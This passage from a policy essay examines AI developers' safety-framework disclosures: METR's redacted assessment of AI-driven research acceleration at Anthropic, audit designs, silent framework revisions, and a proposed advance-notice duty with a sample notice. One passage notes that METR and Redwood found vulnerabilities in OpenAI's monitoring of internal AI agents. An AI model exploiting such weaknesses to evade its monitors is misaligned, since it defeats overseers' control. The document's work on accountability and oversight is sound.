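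In the main analysis, the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when other developers' models were added. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

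Readers can check only part of METR's assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction mattered, so they know which conclusions they must take on trust.

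Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a rough consistency check. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She estimates that to double overall progress without extra compute, Anthropic would have to find algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding them, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of that figure. She raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but Cotra's assumptions are simple and METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

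Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders would need this kind of check to verify a promise like OpenAI's 20% computing pledge.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

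### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had access to the private version of the August Risk Report, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written internally. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

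The threshold in Anthropic's policy was a doubling, and the indicator of 1.97 was just below it. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it would have been equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration by November.

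Anthropic's public wording also left part of its own test unanswered. Anthropic said "not yet", which describes the present, but its policy also counts an expected doubling. A reader in August could not tell whether Anthropic expected its next models to take it past 2. If it did, that expectation could have met that part of the threshold months before the prospectus.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

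His argument is serious, because a report that helped competitors accelerate would increase the danger it was meant to measure. It is less persuasive for information about safeguards. If Anthropic disclosed that its system for recording critical AI development would be three months late, no competitor could use this to train a better model, although a thief might find it useful. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment, which would let people with legal authority question the company without giving the evidence to its rivals.

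### Checking an expectation

A reviewer can check a statement of fact against records. If Anthropic wrote that a monitor was running on 15 July, METR could ask for that day's logs. Anthropic's November statement that it expected progress to double is harder to check. That month's logs cannot prove the forecast wrong, and even if progress slows in 2027, Anthropic may have had good reasons for making it.

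A reviewer can still ask whether the company really held the expectation and whether its evidence supported it. These questions are difficult to answer when people inside the company disagree. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, according to Brinsa, and METR's own team was not unanimous about the pace. The leadership of a divided company could truthfully report whichever team's forecast suited it. Interviews in October are also an imperfect guide to what people thought in July, because the interviewees have seen newer models since then.

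METR received Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance. If it had been able to publish them, readers could eventually have compared them with the results. One wrong forecast proves little, but a series of errors in the same direction would suggest that the forecasters were biased or that the company chose which forecasts to show. Anthropic could let METR publish forecasts after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors.

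METR would have needed other records to judge an anticipated deviation, because its November assessment covered how quickly dangerous capabilities might arrive, not when the planned safeguards would be ready. As in the Hope Creek investigation, it would have needed dated records, in this case the forecasts for each safeguard and a list of who received them. It would also have needed the minutes of any decision to launch anyway, to see whether the company was still trying to keep its promise.

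### How much an auditor would need to see

Two groups of researchers have proposed more regular arrangements. Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework. They outline minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. These differ in what information the reviewer considers, when the review takes place and how much the company discloses afterwards. They acknowledge that such reviews cost money and can create security risks.

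Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposing that auditors verify companies' safety claims using deep, secure access to private information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest relies on audits of particular systems over a limited period, while the highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The highest level would suit a company whose forecasts change every week, but it would also require the most trust in the auditor's security.

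METR has already worked with AI companies at several levels of access. METR (2025) described its plan to extend risk assessment across the industry, and the following spring it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

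The table compares what each kind of access could reveal about a safeguard that a company expects to deliver late.

| Kind of check | What the reviewer can use | What it could reveal about the late safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Annual procedural check | Records of whether the company followed its procedures | Whether the company reported the delay where its policy required |
| Review of a report, as in October | The company's internal account | A delay the company wrote down but withheld from the public |
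| Assessment inside the company, as in November | Data, forecasts and interviews the company agrees to provide | A forecast that contradicts the public account |
| Direct test, as at OpenAI | The safeguard itself | Whether it works now, but not when it will be ready |
| Continuous verification | Current records throughout the year | A change in the forecast soon after staff record it |

A reviewer can get more access without the public getting more evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November METR saw far more sensitive material, and Anthropic redacted most of what mattered. A company may open its records more willingly if it controls what is published. An auditor could accept this and still be useful, provided the company could not redact the auditor's verdict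 on whether the company expects to keep its commitments.

The auditor would also have to visit at the right time. In the hardware example, 140 days pass between the April forecast and the launch. One annual visit on a random day has a 38% chance of falling within that period. If the auditor then took 30 days to report, the chance of a warning before the launch would be 30%. Annual audits like those Illinois will require from 2028 could therefore easily miss the problem unless the company also had to tell its auditor about new forecasts between visits.

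METR's own reviews took more than 30 days to reach the public. The August Risk Report described the situation on 15 July, so Anthropic's policy required the company to publish it by 14 August. METR's reviews appeared at least 67 and 83 days after the report was published. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and anyone deciding whether to use it had only the company's own account of the pace of its research.

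## What the cases share and how a duty could be written

The table compares eight company episodes with six legal regimes. In the company rows, the trigger is whatever prompted the company to disclose something.

| Case | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing shortfalls, 2024 | Its review of the old policy | Public | Afterwards, together with looser rules | Four listed shortfalls | None |
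| Anthropic's insider exclusion, 2025 | A policy amendment | Public | 8 days before the standard applied | An amended footnote and a reason | Criticism |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Board approval of a new policy | Public | The day the change took effect | New text and reasons | Criticism |
| Anthropic's research threshold, 2026 | A share offering | Investors and public | 8 days before it announced meeting the threshold | The threshold and a general basis | Possible investor lawsuits |
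| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2024 | A letter from senators | The senators | 71 days after a press report | A statement that the pledge stood | None |
| Google's model card, 2025 | A journalist's question | Press | 8 days after release | A promise of a later report | Criticism from lawmakers |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | None known | Public | 102 days after the deadline | The finished framework | Criticism |
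| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | The model's release | Public | Launch day | A note calling the clause ambiguous | Alleged violation, no known penalty |
| California's SB 53 | A material change to the framework | Public | Up to 30 days afterwards | New text and a justification | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Code | Reasonable grounds to expect a material failure | Nobody outside, unless the AI Office asks | No deadline for the assessment | Assessment and remediation plan | Harder to prove compliance with the AI Act |
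| US securities rules | A known trend reasonably likely to be material | Investors | Next quarterly or annual report | The trend and its likely effect | SEC action, sometimes lawsuits |
| US water permits | A planned change that may cause a violation | Permitting agency | Before the change | The planned change | Daily penalties |
| UK financial rules | Information suggesting a serious problem may occur | Financial regulator | Immediately | The rule, circumstances and remedy | Fines or loss of authorisation |
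| US nuclear licences | An expected miss of a time limit | Nuclear regulator | Before the violation | Cause, repairs and added risk | Shutdown, unless the regulator grants more time |

None of these companies announced that it expected to miss a safeguard. Most spoke when a separate event prompted them, such as a launch, a share sale or a question from outside the company. Anthropic's statements about its research thresholds came closest to advance notice, but they were forecasts of what its models would be able to do.

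Factories, banks and nuclear plants have to report an expected problem to an official who can respond. An expected problem also triggers a duty under the European Code, but the company can keep the resulting assessment to itself. California requires no disclosure until the company has changed its framework.

Companies also tend to explain why they revised a framework without listing everything they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive frameworks from seven companies and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. Six companies had published such accounts, covering eight of the revisions studied. Someone who read only those accounts would have missed 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. The figure is 30% if an account gets credit for naming the type of commitment without explaining how it changed.

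Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakenings out of their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, deleted "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for accelerated research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Only Anthropic's 2024 revision showed the opposite pattern, and the company also listed its own shortfalls at the time.

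The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder and checked the coding with versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. The models' codings often differed from Zhu's on whether a vague announcement was specific enough. Counting changes also gives a trivial weakening the same weight as a serious one. Still, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions. SB 53's requirement to publish a justification has not visibly helped, since the share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after.

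### A model duty

The clauses below could go into a statute, a regulator's code or a company's own framework, although a company could delete them from its framework. The numbers in them are starting points for negotiation.

> 1. The duty covers every public commitment to assess or reduce severe risks, including goals with dates. It applies when the company expects to breach a commitment, plans a revision that weakens one, or intends to rely on a disputed reading of one.

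A duty limited to breaches would not have covered the end of Anthropic's pause commitment or, if OpenAI's reading was right, the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities", and the last part of the clause would make that binding. The duty should cover dated goals because companies increasingly prefer them to promises. The Roadmap goals in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would stay non-binding under this clause, but Anthropic would have to announce if it expected to miss one.

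The duty also needs a materiality test based on harm to the public. A deviation should count as material if it could meaningfully raise the risk to people outside the company, or deprive them of information they need to judge that risk. Anthropic's three-day testing delay would not qualify. For revisions, a regulator could start from Zhu's criteria, under which a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

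> 2. Notice is due to a recipient when the company's forecast of a deviation reaches the level set for that recipient, or when the company's evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe the forecast should have reached it. Notice is always due when the company decides to deviate.

A percentage threshold is easy to check against a dated forecast, but a team under pressure can write 24% when the limit is 25%. A "reasonable grounds" test depends on the evidence, so a team can't avoid disclosure just by writing a lower number, but honest lawyers may disagree about when the evidence is strong enough. Using both tests gives the company a clear rule for ordinary cases and lets the regulator challenge suspicious forecasts.

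The right percentage depends on the cost of mistakes. Let m be the harm from failing to warn of a deviation that happens, c the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability of the deviation. A warning is worthwhile when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + m)

A false alarm to the board wastes part of a meeting. If failing to warn the board does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should warn it once the probability of a deviation reaches 10%. If the ratio for a regulator is three to one, the threshold is 25%. A false alarm to the public can drive away customers and teach readers to ignore warnings. If it does as much harm as failing to warn the public, the threshold is 50%. For a commitment that guards against mass deaths, failing to warn would do more harm, so every threshold should be lower.

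> 3. The company notifies each recipient by the deadline in this table.

| Recipient | Forecast that makes notice due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 10% | Within 7 days |
| Regulator, or an approved outside reviewer where no regulator exists | 25% | Within 7 days |
| Public | 50%, or a decision to deviate | Within 14 days, and at least 30 days before the deviation |

In the earlier example of the late security hardware, the 42% forecast of 14 April would reach the board and the regulator by 21 April, 133 days before the launch. The executives' decision of 20 May would reach the public by 3 June, 90 days before the launch rather than the five days in the original example.

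A company that discovers the problem too late to give 30 days' notice would have to postpone the launch or the amendment. There should be a narrow exception for cases where waiting would itself be dangerous, such as when the company must switch off a flawed safeguard. The company could then act at once and notify everyone the same day.

> 4. The notice states the commitment, the expected gap, its cause, its probability, the interim safeguards and the date of the final decision. For a revision, it also lists every weakened commitment.

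The decision date shows outsiders how long they have to respond. The list follows Zhu's proposal that companies identify each material change and its direction in a form readers can check. A marked-up copy of the framework would help, but readers would still have to separate the important edits from minor ones such as punctuation fixes.

> 5. The company updates the notice within seven days if the forecast moves by 15 percentage points, or if the cause, the safeguards or the decision date changes. It closes the notice by reporting what happened.

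If the hardware arrived early, the company would withdraw its warning and give the reason. The closing reports would let outsiders count how many warnings had come true.

> 6. The company may withhold details from the public only to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or national security. It may not withhold the existence of the notice, the general subject of the commitment, or whether it expects to keep that commitment.

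California law already contains most of the rules this would need. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as security permits, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. A notice would also need a limit on how long details stay secret. The European Code sets a limit for a related problem, generally letting a company delay outside evaluators from publishing their findings by at most 30 business days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The limit for a notice could run from the day the company closes the gap.

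> 7. An honest forecast is not misleading merely because it proves wrong, and a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing. Timely notice reduces the penalty for a later breach but does not suspend the commitment.

This protection should cover employees as well as the company, but not forecasts the company disbelieved when it gave them. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that corporate self-reporting schemes reduce the company's penalties and often shield the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare. An engineer who records an unwelcome forecast has done nothing wrong, so her protection should not depend on whether her employer files a notice. Stelling and colleagues already grade frameworks on whether they commit to a culture in which staff speak up about non-compliance.

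### A sample notice

Norwick Systems is an invented company. Its framework promises an outside test before release, and its testers are running late.

| Item | Norwick's notice of 9 August 2027 |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Section 4.2: "An outside laboratory will test every model above the biological threshold before release." |
| Expected gap | Norwick plans to release its N4 model on 12 October. The laboratory expects to report on 9 November, 28 days later. |
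| Type | Expected breach. Norwick does not plan to change the clause. |
| Cause | Two of the laboratory's five qualified testers left in July. Norwick has found no other laboratory that could start before October. |
| Probability | 60%. There is an 80% chance that the report will miss the release date and, if it does, a 75% chance that Norwick will release N4 anyway. |
| Interim safeguards | Until the laboratory reports, only 200 vetted business customers may use N4. The model refuses all requests for laboratory protocols, and staff review flagged conversations within four hours. |
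| Remaining weakness | Norwick's own staff cannot judge whether some of the model's practical advice would work. |
| Decision date | The board will decide on 7 September between a restricted release and a delay until 16 November. |
| Withheld | The laboratory's name and the list of tests, to prevent misuse. The regulator has both. |
| Next update | 6 September, or within seven days of a significant change. |
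| Internal record | Entry 31 in the forecast register, sealed on 2 August. |
| Certification | The framework officer has questioned both teams and certifies that 60% is the company's honest best estimate. |

Readers would have 29 days to respond before the board's decision. Another laboratory could offer to help, a customer could postpone a contract, or the regulator could ask whether a four-hour review is fast enough. They could do little with a vaguer statement such as "our safety measures may not keep pace with our models".

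### When a company would report itself

A company that fills in such a form gives its critics evidence, so it needs a reason to be honest. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Let r be the penalty after reporting, F the penalty if caught, and p the chance of detection. A company that cares only about its expected costs reports when

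r < p × F

With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and an assumed 20% chance of detection, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $200,000. It would report if reporting cost less than that. SB 53 sets no discount for self-reporting, so reporting could in principle cost the full $1 million, and on these numbers the company would stay silent.

A discount for reporting need not encourage violations. If the penalty after reporting is $199,000, a company considering a breach faces almost the same expected penalty as it would without the discount. Suppose 100 companies have committed the same violation. If the state caught a fifth of them and fined each $1 million, it would collect $20 million. If all 100 reported, it would collect $19.9 million without having to detect any of them. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The state saves on detection,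 and companies face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. But the state must still look for companies that stay silent, or none would have a reason to report.

Legislators weakened the incentive to report when they cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, a change recorded in the California Assembly analysis. With a $10 million maximum and the same chance of detection, a company would report whenever reporting carried a penalty below $2 million.

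Reputation changes the calculation. Let A be the business a company loses by announcing the problem and C the business it loses if someone else exposes it. The company now reports when

r + A < p × (F + C)

Suppose a company would lose $3 million in contracts if it announced a deviation and $10 million if the deviation were exposed. With a $1 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is $2.2 million, so the company would stay quiet even if the state waived the penalty for companies that came forward. With the waiver, it would announce only if the chance of detection were above 27%. A confidential notice to a regulator might cost only $500,000 in lost business. The company would then report even if it had to pay the full penalty, because the total of $1.5 million is less than $2.2 million. This is another reason to notify the regulator before the public.

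Advance notice has a further cost because others may stop the company from going ahead. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves this out because it concerns acts already committed. In the hardware example, a three-month delay would cost $900 million. If a public notice raised the chance of that delay by only one percentage point, it would add $9 million to the expected cost of reporting, for a total of at least $12 million. Exposure and the Californian penalty together cost $11 million, so the company would have no financial reason to report even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting the less expensive choice.

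An effective duty therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to report, scaled to the company's revenue. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of global turnover, which would be $480 million for a company with $16 billion in annual revenue. A 20% chance of paying that fine has an expected cost of $96 million, well above the cost of reporting. But the EU has no duty of advance notice to which this fine could apply.

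The 20% figure is also a guess, and probably too high for a forecast that never leaves the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. An authority can raise the chance of detection most cheaply by making sure companies keep records it can later inspect.

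### Checking what a company believed

To establish in September what a company expected in April, an investigator needs evidence from April. The basic record is a register in which the responsible team enters its probability of missing each commitment every month, with the date, the reasons and the names of everyone who received the figure. The team should add new entries without overwriting old ones. Keeping records early matters here for a reason the European Code gives in a recital on serious incidents: relevant information is often scattered and may be lost before anyone knows it matters.

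If a company does not want outsiders to read a register entry while the problem is unresolved, it can instead publish the entry's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Zhu used the same method so that readers could detect any change to the framework versions in his public collection.

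The company should add a long random string to each file before sealing it. Otherwise, if a file contained only a percentage, an outsider could hash every possibility from 0% to 100% and look for a match. The company could also seal one optimistic and one pessimistic forecast and later open whichever looked better. To prevent this, the rules should allow only one numbered entry per commitment per month and require the company to open every entry after a fixed period, such as a year.

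Sealing proves when someone wrote a forecast, but the forecast could still be insincere. Personal certification gives at least one executive a reason to question it. The US water-permit rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, require permit holders to sign and certify their reports. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in one faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in prison, or both. An AI company's framework officer could certify that she had asked every relevant team and that the notice gave the company's best estimate. If the register showed that the security team had told her 70% and she had certified 20%, she would have to explain the difference.

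Over time, outsiders can also score the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the company missed the commitment and 0 if it kept it. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for five invented forecasts.

| Commitment | Forecast of a miss | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
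| Internal monitor | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Outside test | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Incident drill | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Public risk report | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.102** |

A company that had forecast a 10% chance of missing each of the five would have scored 0.33, and one that had forecast 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

A team also always gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose a team believes that a miss is 70% likely. If it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it reports 40% to stay below the level for public notice, its expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4², or 0.30.

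Five forecasts are too few to distinguish bias from bad luck, so a regulator would need several years of results or would have to pool them across companies. A good warning may also prevent what it predicts, which is a more awkward problem. If the board reads a 70% forecast of a missed deadline, pays for faster delivery and meets the deadline, the team that made the forecast gets a squared error of 0.49. Scorers can reduce this problem by asking teams for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a miss if the budget and launch date stay the same, and leaving out cases where either changed.

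### Objections and replies

A company could meet the duty by warning about everything, as lawyers do in prospectuses. This would take a lot of work, because each notice must include a cause, interim safeguards and a decision date. Scoring the forecasts would also expose it. If a company has 20 commitments, forecasts a 50% chance of missing each and misses two, it scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for each. Forecasting 10% for everything is also uninformative, but a regulator could ask why the company had rated the two commitments it missed as no more at risk than the 18 it met.

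It is harder to prevent companies from making vaguer commitments. A company that promises "appropriate" security will rarely have to announce that it expects to fall short, so the duty rewards vague drafting, which already makes frameworks difficult to check. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds when revising their frameworks, even without a duty of advance notice. The model duty would treat removing a number as a weakening that requires notice. That protects precise commitments a company has already made, but does nothing about a company that was vague from the start. To address that, the law would have to specify minimum content, such as a measurable threshold and a date for each major safeguard. Without such a minimum, a duty of notice could leave the public with less precise frameworks than it has now.

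Staff may also argue less freely if they expect a regulator to read what they write. Anthropic employees debated versions of the new policy for more than a year, and a rule exposing every draft would have pushed that debate into unrecorded conversations. The model duty's public level is high enough to keep proposals and minority opinions private, and the register contains a team's forecast without the arguments behind it. Because the team must make an entry every month, nobody has to decide whether to create an embarrassing document, and a missing entry is a violation. Some caution would remain, because a team that knows the regulator will call if it enters 25% has a reason to enter 20%, and it may take years of scored forecasts to reveal the habit.

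Attackers are a more serious concern than rivals. The company could withhold an unannounced launch date from rivals as a trade secret. If it expects to miss a security commitment, its public notice should say only that, and the company should give the details once it has closed the gap, so that it doesn't show thieves where it is weak. A regulator holding every company's notices would still have a list of the industry's current weaknesses, which would make it a target. SB 53 already requires California's Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal models to staff with a specific need to know. For the most sensitive gaps, officials could read the file at the company without taking a copy.

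A company might also treat notice as permission. It could announce in June that it will skip a safeguard in September, and call itself transparent. Under the water-permit rules, a factory that gives notice must still follow its permit. An AI company can usually avoid such a rule by amending its framework, so under the model duty a weaker clause can't take effect until 30 days after public notice. If Anthropic had been under this duty in February 2026, its pause commitment would have stayed in force for another month, giving critics, customers and legislators time to respond.

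After those 30 days the company could still go ahead, but it would have been honest about constraints, as Williams and Freund preferred. Whether anyone can then stop it depends on other rules, such as the European Commission's power to restrict a model. Because reporting alone doesn't stop the company, the discount for reporting also has to be set carefully. If the penalty for an announced breach is far below the expected penalty for a concealed one, the company can budget for the reduced penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's condition limits the discount to the amount just large enough to make reporting worthwhile.
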